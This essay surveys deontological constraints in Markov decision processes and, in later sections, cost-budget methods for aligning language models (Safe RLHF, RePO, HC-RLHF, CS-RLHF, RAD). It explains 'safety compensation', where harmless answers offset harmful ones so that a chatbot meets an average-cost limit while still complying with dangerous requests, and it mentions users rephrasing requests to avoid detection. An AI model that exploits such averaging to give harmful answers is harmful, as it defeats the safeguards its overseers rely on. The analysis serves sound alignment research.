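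A budget can also give the clerk too little reason to look for information. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that a host who must not serve meat to vegetarians has to find out whether a guest is one. Learning that she has always lived in Texas makes it unlikely that she is vegetarian but doesn't settle the question. Similarly, if a phone call to the owner would settle whether she has consented, the clerk should presumably make it. But a clerk with enough budget left to act without calling will skip the call if making it reduces its reward.

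A designer can tolerate mistakes without permitting planned violations by limiting only the chance that an act is a violation. Let c(s, a) be that chance, given what the clerk knows in state s. The rule is

c(s, a) ≤ 0.1 for every act a that the policy might choose in s

Opening a file in reliance on the unreliable register has a c of 0.1, so it passes. Opening a file that the clerk knows to be private has a c of 1, so it fails, however rarely the lottery clerk's number comes up. Barrington (2022) models absolutists similarly in *Deontological decision theory*, using a rule called Filtered Maximization. The agent discards acts whose expected "duty value" is too low and chooses the act with the highest expected value from the rest. In an MDP, this would mean deleting acts that are too likely to be violations as well as those that certainly are.

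A fixed penalty can draw the same distinction if the designer can cap the gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which saving any number of lives adds at most 100 to an act's utility, while killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. An agent that maximises expected utility will never knowingly kill an innocent person, but it may accept a risk of up to 10% to save enough people. It can't justify killing by randomising the decision. If it kills with probability 0.1 and gains 100 only when it kills, the expected utility is 0.1 × (100 − 1,000), or −90, which is worse than doing nothing.

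Tenenbaum doubts that deontologists should rely on such calculations. He holds that prohibitions apply to intentional acts, and that risk matters because it changes which act someone performs. He supposes that, given his driving and his terrible aim, a man might be more likely to die riding in his car than if he fired a few shots at the man from ten metres. Even then, he counts only the shooting as endangering the man.

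The clerk's equivalent would be guessing the password to a private file. If one guess in ten succeeds, the attempt stays within a 10% limit on risk, just as relying honestly on the register does. To forbid guessing, the designer has to give the attempt itself a cost of 1, whether or not it succeeds.

### A limit on each act or on the total

A risk that seems acceptable for one act may not seem acceptable for a thousand. In the earlier example, one register entry in a thousand is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n openings is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

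| Files opened | Chance of at least one violation | Expected number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 10 |

A limit of 0.001 on each act permits all of this, but a budget of 0.01 on the undiscounted total runs out after ten files. The clerk has to wait at the eleventh file, even though the evidence of its owner's consent is as good as it was for the first ten.

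Discounting can make the limit on the total as permissive as the limit on each act. With γ = 0.9, a clerk that opens one file at every step forever has a discounted total of 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so it never exceeds the budget.

Huemer uses criminal trials to argue against limiting the total risk. Suppose knowingly punishing the innocent is absolutely prohibited, and a society limits its total risk of punishing innocent people. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit, millions of trials will take the total risk far above it. The rule would therefore prohibit almost any criminal justice system in a large society.

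Giving each jury its own total would make a defendant's protection depend on an earlier trial unrelated to his. One jury might need to be 95% certain of guilt, while another needs to be 99% certain because it has already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence. The eleventh file owner's protection also depends on what happened to others, though she benefits from it. In both cases, the agent's record affects how it may treat the next person, which a side constraint rules out. A limit on each act treats the first owner and the thousandth alike, but it leaves a 63% chance that the clerk will wrong at least one owner.

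### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that an absolutist can't solve the problem by limiting the risk of each act. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman ought to kill a skier who does this on purpose, but he may never kill one who doesn't realise the danger.

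Suppose the limit is 10%, and each of the two skiers independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one alone is within the limit and therefore permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so shooting both is impermissible.

The absolutist could reply that the rule applies only to single acts. Jackson and Smith then imagine a marksman skilled enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single act with a 15% risk, so the rule would forbid it while permitting the same two killings with two bullets.

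The designer of an MDP has to decide what counts as one action, which raises the same problem. Suppose each file the clerk opens has a 0.1% chance of involving a violation. If the clerk opens files one at a time, a limit of 0.001 per action permits each opening. If it opens them in batches of a hundred, each batch has a 9.5% chance of including a violation, and the same limit forbids it. Similarly, a robot that chooses ten movements a second is allowed ten times as much risk per second as one that chooses a single movement. Expected total cost has an advantage here because, without discounting, it is the same however the designer divides the agent's behaviour into actions.

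In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend the threshold by basing the constraint on what each individual may object to. Neither skier has more than an 8% chance of being an innocent victim, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. In the clerk's case, the limit would apply to each owner's risk. A batch of a hundred files would be allowed, since no owner faces a risk above 0.001.

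This reply suits a deontologist who accepts Nozick's argument from the separateness of persons, because it doesn't add up risks to different people. But Huemer notes that the difficulty remains when an agent repeatedly imposes risks on the same person. He also describes a case in which a limit for each person gives an appalling result. A soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer choose one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it with a missile, killing a million non-combatants. A limit of 10% per person forbids the shot but permits the missile, because each non-combatant in the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed.

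The soldier with the missile resembles the lottery clerk, who also imposes a risk of only 10% on each owner, so the distinction between risking and planning a violation helps with Huemer's case. If the designer measures risk after any random choice the agent arranges, the limit forbids firing the missile, because it is certain to kill innocent people wherever the computer aims it.

Tenenbaum describes a case without a deliberate lottery, in which driving to a shop for running shoes would release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each individual's risk is only about one in seven billion, but the drive is clearly wrong. A limit on the risk to each person, even one that takes account of lotteries, still needs something more to rule out acts like this.

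### What a series of acts adds

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) answers Jackson and Smith by denying that a set of separate choices needs its own risk limit. Like Johnson, he holds that an agent may not commit one violation now to avoid committing several later, and he infers that deontologists shouldn't add up an agent's violations across choices. A marksman who shoots both skiers with one bullet still makes two choices if he could have shot either skier alone. Tarsney compares this to pressing one button that both sends a white lie to a friend and steals money for charity.

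Tarsney admits that his answer has a drawback. If the marksman can only kill both skiers or neither, he faces one choice with a 15% risk and may not shoot. Whether he may kill both therefore depends on whether he could have killed just one. Applied to the clerk, Tarsney's view supports a limit on each opening but not on the number of openings.

It also leaves the designer to choose the number. Tarsney shows that, in the simplest cases, an agent should avoid an act if the chance that it is forbidden is at least one half. His argument assumes that fulfilling an obligation outranks every ordinary benefit and violating one is worse than every ordinary loss. At even odds, the safe act is then at least as likely as the risky one to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. But a limit of one half is far too lenient for serious wrongs. It would let a judge punish someone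 who has a 49% chance of being innocent, which Tarsney doesn't endorse. He leaves room for stricter limits on other grounds.

Tenenbaum accepts what Jackson and Smith treat as a paradox, that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act in it is permissible. Suppose somebody brings a dog to a large office where one colleague has an allergy. The dog would cause a reaction only if it got stuck in a lift with that colleague. An occasional ride with the dog is fine, but if its owner becomes the lift operator and takes it along all day, the risk becomes serious, even though no single ride is more dangerous than before. The owner has now adopted a policy, which Tenenbaum counts as a further act that can be wrong in itself. He likewise holds that setting up a system of criminal justice is a different act from conducting a trial.

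For the clerk, this suggests limiting the risk of each opening and having the employer decide separately whether to put the clerk to work at all. The employer could use Sven Ove Hansson's principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. On those terms, file owners who also rely on the clerk for prompt answers might accept a register with a few errors.

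The employer needs the expected total to make this decision. At a 0.001 chance of violation per file, a clerk that opens a million files will commit about a thousand violations. The employer may decide this is too many and pay for a better register first. If the limit on each opening stays in place, the clerk can't use the improvement to open files it knows are private.

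## How have researchers tried to build duties into Markov decision processes?

Between 2021 and 2025, researchers who set out to give machines ethical duties published designs that use cost budgets, outright bans and rankings of duties. The moral theory a design is named after doesn't always indicate which of these it uses.

### Three moral theories for one car

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give two reasons for keeping ethics out of the reward function. A small change to the reward can change behaviour in ways nobody predicted, and a single reward forces the developer to convert moral and practical values into the same units. In their system, the developer writes an ordinary MDP for the task and a separate moral principle, ρ, which classifies every policy as moral or immoral. The system then solves

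maximise V(π) over all policies π

subject to ρ(π)

where V(π) is the policy's expected reward. They offer three principles, each a simplified version of a moral theory.

Divine command theory holds that an act is wrong if God forbids it. The developer lists forbidden states, and a policy is moral only if

T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every forbidden state f

Here T is the probability that the policy's action in s leads to f. This is a ban that neither a good record nor a large gain can lift. But it rules out any action with even a small chance of reaching a forbidden state. If "file read without consent" were such a state, a clerk with a slightly unreliable register could never open a file.

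In virtue ethics, an act is right if a virtuous person would do it. To encode this, the developer supplies recordings of a moral exemplar, and the system may take an action in a state only if the exemplar took it there in at least one recording. This has the same effect as deleting every other action. The system must also avoid states that no recording covers.

The remaining principle uses prima facie duties, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross. The developer attaches a penalty to the neglect of each duty and sets a tolerance, τ. A policy is moral if

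E[ total penalty for neglected duties ] ≤ τ

This is an expected-cost constraint in which the penalties are the costs and τ is the budget. Penalties can't be negative, so the system can't earn credits. But all the duties share one total, so the system can neglect one duty more if it neglects another less. The definition doesn't discount later penalties, but the version that Svegliato and colleagues give to the linear-programming solver does.

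A budget is an odd way to represent Ross's theory because it lets a duty give way to anything that brings reward. For Ross, a prima facie duty can give way to a weightier duty, such as when somebody breaks a promise in order to help at an accident.

### What the car did with its tolerance

Svegliato and colleagues tested the principles on a simulated car that has to cross a city. On each road, the car meets heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2. It then chooses to drive at the speed limit, 10 miles per hour below it or 10 above it. The researchers count speeding as hazardous, and driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic as inconsiderate. Under the prima facie principle, both neglect a duty of careful operation. Driving below the limit when there are few pedestrians neglects a less important duty of smooth operation.

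They measured a "price of morality", the largest loss of value, across all starting states, from making the car follow an ethical principle. The table gives it as a percentage for three journeys.

| Principle | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | No hazardous driving | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Divine command | No hazardous or inconsiderate driving | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
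| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 6 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 21.4 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplar | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Virtue ethics | Exemplar who also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

The stricter divine command and the cautious exemplar rest on very different moral theories, but they delay the car by exactly the same amount because they effectively impose the same ban. The exemplar drives at the limit when there are few pedestrians and below it when there are many. The divine command also lets the car crawl along an empty street, but a car trying to save time has no reason to do that.

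A tolerance of zero would require the same driving again. Raising it to 9 therefore cuts the price on the first journey from about 21% to about 8%. In the example that Svegliato and colleagues illustrate, the reduction comes from the first road, where the car sometimes speeds when pedestrian traffic is light and doesn't slow down when it is heavy. The car drives carefully on every other road, so the pedestrians on the first road bear all of the extra risk, much like the owner of the first file when the clerk uses its whole budget at the start.

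They also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car to meet a requirement. The car could speed in light traffic, or drive at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per journey on average. It could never speed in heavy traffic. Each expert tried once by changing the reward and once by setting penalties and a tolerance. With penalties and a tolerance, every expert produced the best policy that met the requirement, and the work took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 when they changed the reward. Most of the reward-based policies either broke the requirement or were slower than necessary.

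This is useful evidence that engineers find a budget easier to set than a reward, though seven people is a small sample. But the requirement was itself mostly a budget, which gave the budget-based method an advantage. Every successful policy also used its whole allowance of one violation. Some policies that counted as failures were slower but committed fewer violations, and someone who considered the duty a real prohibition would have preferred them.

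The "never" in the requirement is harder to express with a tolerance. Suppose speeding in heavy traffic has a penalty of 100 and the tolerance is 1. A policy can still speed there with probability 0.01, although the fastest policy might save more time by using its tolerance on other violations.

### Obligations defined by expected utility

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write duties as formulas instead of costs. Their logic is called Expected Act Utilitarianism, and it defines obligation as follows:

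An agent ought to see to it that A holds if and only if every optimal policy guarantees A.

An optimal policy has the highest expected utility. To check whether an agent is obligated to ensure a condition A, a program finds the agent's optimal policy, removes every action that the policy doesn't use, and tests whether A holds in the remaining model. This check took 20 to 25 seconds per formula for a model with 50,000 states.

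Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, so its optimal policy is to take the shortest route, which almost always crosses a playground. Under the definition, the drone therefore has no obligation to avoid the playground. It even has an obligation to make crossing the playground likely, because its optimal policy guarantees that a crossing is likely.

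Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat ethical obligations as requirements that the design team receives from outside and can't negotiate. If the optimal policy doesn't meet one, an algorithm changes the policy until it does. For the drone, the requirement is to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75.

The algorithm can calculate which small changes to the policy would raise expected utility and which would raise the probability of avoiding the playground. When it followed the average of the two directions, the probability rose to nearly 1, but utility fell from 142 to just under 110. The researchers then had the algorithm raise the probability whenever it was below 0.75 and raise utility the rest of the time. Utility settled at almost 120, and the probability hovered around 0.75. Like a Lagrangian method, this procedure returns to increasing reward as soon as the agent is within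 its limit.

They distinguish their problem from a CMDP because they limit an undiscounted probability instead of a discounted cost, so a late crossing counts as much as an early one. But the requirement is still a chance constraint that lets the drone cross the playground in up to 25% of flights. It would be equivalent to an undiscounted budget of 0.25 if the first crossing in each flight had a cost of 1 and later crossings had no cost.

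The wind makes some risk unavoidable, but the safest policy avoids the playground with a probability of 0.998. The drone can therefore use nearly all of the permitted 25% risk to take a shorter route. The requirement also doesn't distinguish between a drone that the wind blows over the playground and one that flies there on purpose. The 0.75 threshold is only an illustration, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that a real one should come from a risk analysis.

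Another of their experiments shows that an agent can obey a rule during training without learning a policy that would obey it unaided. In 24 randomly generated grid worlds, an agent had to avoid coins that would have earned it reward. A shield, a filter that blocks forbidden actions, kept it away from the coins while it learned. When the agent learned only to increase its utility, it never broke the rule, but without the shield its policy would have avoided the coins less than 20% of the time. When training also raised the probability of compliance, the average rose to just below the required level. They suggest that a designer could then remove the shield, but an average below the required level is weak support for doing so.

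### Improving a policy one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas use the same logic with a different algorithm:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. In one state, calculate the probability of meeting the requirement after each available action, assuming that the agent follows its current policy from then on.
3. Discard the actions for which this probability is too low.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if it is an improvement, and move on to the next state.

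The algorithm stops when no single permitted change would improve its policy. It provably always reaches such a point, but the resulting policy may be far from the best. It found the best policy in a problem with four states, but in one with six states it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, when the best was worth 78.71. Occasional random changes helped it escape such points, but at most 42 runs in 100 found the best policy for a formula that required the agent to avoid a hazard until it reached a goal.

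This algorithm prevents some of the averaging that a budget allows. The formula limits only the probability calculated from the starting state, but step 3 applies the same limit in every state from which the agent can still meet the requirement. A very safe branch therefore can't offset a dangerous one. The policies are also deterministic, so the agent can't decide at random whether to commit a violation.

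### Is a deontic constraint deontological?

A utilitarian can use deontic logic too. If an agent's obligations are whatever its optimal policies guarantee, then changing the utilities changes the obligations, and under some utilities the agent could be obliged to kill. A deontologist would reject this definition of obligation.

According to Makarova and Abbas, the definition implies that when an agent has both a mission and a duty, the duty must come from a second, unstated reward function. In a form of lexicographic priority, the agent must first find all the policies that maximise this second reward, and then choose the one among them that is best for the mission.

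They admit that nobody has the second reward function, and they suspect that for some formulas no reward added up step by step would work. The designer would then have to assign a utility to each complete history, using a rule for deciding which histories were best. That rule would be a logical formula, which is what the utilities were supposed to explain. They acknowledge that this circularity seems to make the utilities unnecessary, which would contradict the basic premise of their logic.

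In practice, whatever the theory behind the logic, a designer writes down a rule and the agent has to follow it. The rule is a prohibition only if the probability in its formula is 1. A probability of 0.75, for example, permits violations. Makarova and Abbas accept that such thresholds can look arbitrary but reply that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of components. That is a good reason to allow for failures, but it doesn't justify violations the agent could easily avoid.

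Formulas can also express rules that a single cost total can't. Makarova and Abbas imagine a home-care robot that should serve breakfast after the shower on most days, but give medication after breakfast every day except fasting days. The breakfast rule is a quota, while the medication rule allows only the stated exception. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas include duties that arise only after the agent has failed in another duty, whereas a cost budget gives no guidance once the agent can no longer meet it. They forced the drone to drift towards the playground and checked that it then had an obligation to head back to the start.

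### Reasons that outrank each other

Lisa Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, divides duties into constraints and tasks. In its example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It might knock people off the bridge, and other people might fall into the water by accident and drown unless the robot pulls them out.

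The robot learns rules that connect facts to duties. For example, if someone is on the bridge, it must not push anyone off, and if someone is in the water, it must rescue them. It also learns which duty has priority when it can't fulfil both, and it chooses at random if it hasn't yet learned a ranking. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, corrects the robot by naming the duty it neglected and the fact that gave rise to it. The robot then adds the rule connecting the two if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it had followed.

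A shield enforces the constraint "do not push" by blocking the actions that would break it, and the robot continues its delivery with the remaining actions. "Rescue" is a task, so the robot abandons the delivery and follows a separate policy it has trained for rescues.

Dargasz makes this division because the robot can respect a constraint while making its delivery, whereas a rescue is a goal in itself, to be achieved as quickly as possible. She also describes a duty that a constraint on costs can't capture. Suppose people who fell into the water were stuck but in no danger of drowning. The robot would have a duty to get them out eventually, but no particular delay would violate it. Computer scientists call a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property, as opposed to a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens.

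For the original bridge, where people can drown, she shows how a CMDP could represent both duties, with one cost for pushing people in and another for letting them drown. If both budgets are zero, the robot may have no permissible action when the duties conflict. She suggests prioritizing the duty not to push by setting the pushing budget to zero and allowing one drowning. But that allowance would also apply when the duties don't conflict, so the robot could cross an empty bridge and leave someone to drown because a rescue would delay the package.

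Her own design avoids this, because only a higher-ranking duty, and no reward for the delivery, can override either duty. This makes it a more faithful version of Ross's theory than the car's tolerance, though Dargasz doesn't present it as one.

In her experiments, the judge trained the robot to rank rescuing above not pushing, so the robot may knock one person into the water to reach another. With that ranking, the duty not to push isn't an absolute side constraint. Many deontologists would object to the ranking, since they think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. If they trained the robot with the opposite ranking, it would never push anyone, however many people were drowning. A fixed ranking ignores how many people are at risk, so it can't express a threshold above which pushing becomes permissible.

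The design may also find conflicts where a person would see none. It counts only one action as fulfilling the duty to rescue, namely the one that the rescue policy selects. If the shield would block that action, the two duties conflict and the higher-ranking duty wins, even if a slightly slower route would save the person without pushing anyone. The rescue policy does have some reason to avoid pushing people in, because it earns its reward only once nobody is left in the water. (As the thesis defines this reward, the robot would also earn it when the last person in the water drowned.)

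### The bridge tests

Dargasz built the bridge as a configurable grid world. The robot couldn't see how long a person in the water had left to live. Three neural networks were trained separately, one to deliver packages, one to rescue people and one to predict which action would push someone off the bridge. The judge was a program with a fixed set of rules.

She reports that in initial tests the robot learned its duties and their ranking from the judge's corrections and acted on them, although the tests also revealed limitations. The shield blocked an action only if the network's score for the risk of pushing someone was above 0.8. The threshold makes little difference if every collision pushes someone in, because accurate scores would then be close to 0 or 1. But if collisions pushed people in only half the time, an accurate score for a collision would be about 0.5, and the shield would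 let the robot walk into people. A ban on pushing can therefore become a lenient limit on risk when a designer implements it.

She compared the robot with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that adds a moral reward to the ordinary one:

total reward = delivery reward + w × moral reward

The method finds the smallest weight w on moral reward for which every optimal policy also earns as much moral reward as possible. The agent still maximizes a weighted sum, but it is guaranteed not to sacrifice moral reward for a faster delivery. The guarantee holds only for the environment for which the designer calculated the weight, and the method requires each action to have a single predictable result. The moral reward also combines the values for pushing and rescuing in one number, so their relative sizes determine what the agent does when the duties conflict. In Dargasz's design, a judge can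 correct the ranking directly. She regards the comparison as further evidence for the reason-based approach.

### What the designs share, and what nobody tested

All these designers keep the task separate from the duty, so they can change one without rewriting the other. All of them also need someone to specify in advance which states or events count as violations. When the world is unpredictable, they mostly accept some risk. Strict bans were feasible for the car because it could detect the pedestrian traffic before choosing its speed.

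The experiments measured whether a system followed its rule, but not whether the rule expressed the duty. The seven experts programmed a requirement that somebody else had written, and the robot's judge was a program that already contained the desired ranking. No environment let an agent commit one violation to prevent several of its own later, so the tests don't address the paradox of deontology. None of the researchers set out to test a duty by raising the reward for breaking it. For example, the robot always earned 1 for a delivery.

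The car would be a good first case for comparing a ban with a budget, because its designers have already programmed both. In their tests, the chance of heavy pedestrian traffic was always 20%. If they lowered it to 1%, a car under the ban, the stricter divine command, would still slow down whenever there were many pedestrians. A car with a budget, or tolerance, might no longer slow down for them, because such a rare violation would add very little to its expected penalty.

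## What happens when a cost budget governs a language model's answers?

The designers of the car and the bridge robot decided by hand which acts had a cost. Nobody can do this for every answer a language model might give, so researchers train a second model to estimate how harmful an answer is. They then usually limit the average of these estimates. A chatbot can stay within this limit and still give many harmful answers if the estimates for its other answers are low enough. A stricter limit can prevent this, but only for the harm that the second model detects.

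### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores from the reward model.

A single ranking of two answers can mix up helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed reply follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. They therefore had crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a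 cost model, C(x, y), which is meant to give harmful answers a positive score and harmless answers a negative one.

If each answer counts as one action, the problem is a CMDP with a single step. Dai and colleagues began with a strict version:

maximise E[R(x, y)]

subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y that the chatbot may give

This limits each act, as a prohibition does. But they considered it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced the constraint with

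E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where the average covers all prompts and answers. (A positive d makes this limit stricter, unlike the budget d in earlier sections.) They enforced it with a Lagrange multiplier. The same step remains common. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also start with a limit on every answer, call it hard to solve with neural networks, and relax it to an average.

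Dai and colleagues applied their method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added them to the training. Crowdworkers judged that the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also found the final version more helpful. Its gains in Elo score, a rating system borrowed from chess, imply that it would beat Alpaca-7B in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

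They also tried seven fixed penalties in place of the adjustable multiplier. The lowest and highest each sacrificed one goal for the other, and those in the middle still gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. This supports the earlier case for a budget over a penalty. But the multiplier fell once the chatbot was within its limit, and in the third round, training tended to maintain the existing level of harmlessness instead of raising it further.

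### Safety compensation

Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones, just as the clerk's credits for encryption offset unauthorised openings. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a chatbot answers two prompts, at costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the chatbot stays within a limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe.

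Suppose every harmless question brings an answer with a cost of −10, and complying with a harmful request costs 5. If a share q of the prompts are harmless, a chatbot that complies with every harmful request has an average cost of

−10q + 5(1 − q)

This is at most zero if q is at least one third. The chatbot can then help with every dangerous request, because enough of the other requests are innocent.

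Peng and colleagues further trained a chatbot that already met the limit on average cost, even though the cost model scored nearly half of its answers as unsafe. Training under that limit did not make the chatbot safer, because its average already complied.

### Counting only positive costs

Their remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), treats every negative cost as zero:

C⁺(x, y) = max(C(x, y), 0)

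The answers with costs of −10 and +5 now count as 0 and 5. Their average is 2.5, which breaks the limit. RePO requires the average of C⁺ to be zero, and because C⁺ is never negative, this zero budget amounts to a prohibition. Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to requiring C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer, which restores the constraint that Safe RLHF began with and then relaxed.

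The training objective is

E[R(x, y)] − λ E[C⁺(x, y)] − β KL(π, π₀)

The last term penalises the chatbot for moving too far from π₀, the version before this training. The penalty weight λ rises whenever the chatbot gives answers that score as harmful, and never falls. A run of safe answers therefore can't reduce the penalty for the next harmful one, whereas it can under an ordinary Lagrangian method.

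In theory, λ can rise without limit. In practice, Peng and colleagues cap it, and with a finite λ the method only discourages harmful answers. Du and colleagues give a formula that shows why. For any fixed score r(x, y), the policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An exponential is never zero. Any answer that was possible before training therefore remains possible, however large the penalty. If the clerk originally opens half of all files and β is 1, a penalty of λ brings the probability of opening a file down to

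1 / (1 + exp(λ − 4))

With λ = 10 the chance is about 0.25%, and with λ = 20 it is about one in nine million. A chance that small may not worry anyone, but RePO's penalty is proportional to the cost, so an answer scored as slightly harmful gets only a slight penalty. If λ is 10 and the cost is 0.1, a gain of more than 1 in helpfulness outweighs the penalty.

The algorithm sorts each batch of answers by their scores. For answers that score as safe, it trains on helpfulness alone. For the others, it trains on (helpfulness − λ × cost) / (1 + λ). If λ is 4, helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and cost has a weight of 0.8, so a harmful answer is still rewarded somewhat for being useful.

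Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains directly on human comparisons, for safety and helpfulness one after the other, and also aims to keep the average cost within a limit.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Scored safe by the cost model | Judged safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
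| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

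Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B clearly shows compensation. The average cost is almost 7 below the limit, but nearly a quarter of the answers score as unsafe. RePO gives the largest share of safe answers for both models, with no loss of helpfulness on average.

Even so, after RePO training, about 4% of one chatbot's answers and 9% of the other's exceed a limit that was supposed to cover every answer. GPT-4 rated between a quarter and a third of the RePO-trained chatbots' answers unsafe. Its ratings mostly cover different prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable. But they are the more independent check, because the cost model used for the other column also guided the training.

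### What the other remedies limit

An average measured on a sample of prompts may look better than the true average. High-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, allows for this error. It works in three steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts for a later test.
2. Train on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs to their average.
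3. Use the reserved prompts to calculate an upper bound on the true average. If the bound is above the limit, reject the chatbot and report that no solution was found.

With a confidence level of 90%, the method returns a chatbot that exceeds the limit at most one time in ten. This doesn't mean that 90% of its answers are safe. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers cost −10 and half cost +5. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is

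−2.5 + 1.28 × 7.5 / √4000 ≈ −2.35

The chatbot passes easily. HC-RLHF makes the average more trustworthy but doesn't prevent compensation.

In 30 trials with a small model, every chatbot that HC-RLHF returned met the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so this is good evidence for the guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits from 0 down to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues point out that this assumption could fail if people rephrase their requests to avoid detection or if harmful requests become more common.

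Certifiable safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), from Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier:

E[R(x, y)] − λ max(E[C(x, y)] − d, 0)

This resembles RePO's objective, but RePO sets negative values to zero before averaging, and CS-RLHF does so afterwards. For the answers with costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, RePO calculates a penalty on 2.5, while CS-RLHF would calculate it on max(−2.5, 0), which is zero. Pandit and colleagues say that they enforce safety on average and not for each answer, and argue that limiting the worst possible answer would make training brittle.

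Unlike a penalty on every violation, a penalty on the excess alone can make opening one file in ten the clerk's single best policy. With λ = 5 and d = 0.1, the clerk's score is

6 + 4p − 5 max(p − 0.1, 0)

When λ is larger than the gain from a violation, the formula's value rises until p reaches 0.1 and then falls, so the formula reproduces the budget exactly. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps the average within any chosen margin of the limit. The required λ grows with the largest possible reward and shrinks as the margin widens, but their experiments use a moderate value that doesn't depend on the largest reward.

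*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces risk-sensitive alignment via dominance (RAD), which compares whole distributions of cost instead of averages. Its ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every level of cost, the trained chatbot is no more likely than the original to give an answer above that level. A chatbot that achieved this couldn't offset a higher chance of high-cost answers by lowering the cost of its other answers.

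Dominance is hard to enforce directly, so RAD uses a substitute. It ranks each chatbot's costs from lowest to highest, compares them at each rank, adds up the improvements, and requires the total to reach a minimum κ:

∫ max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

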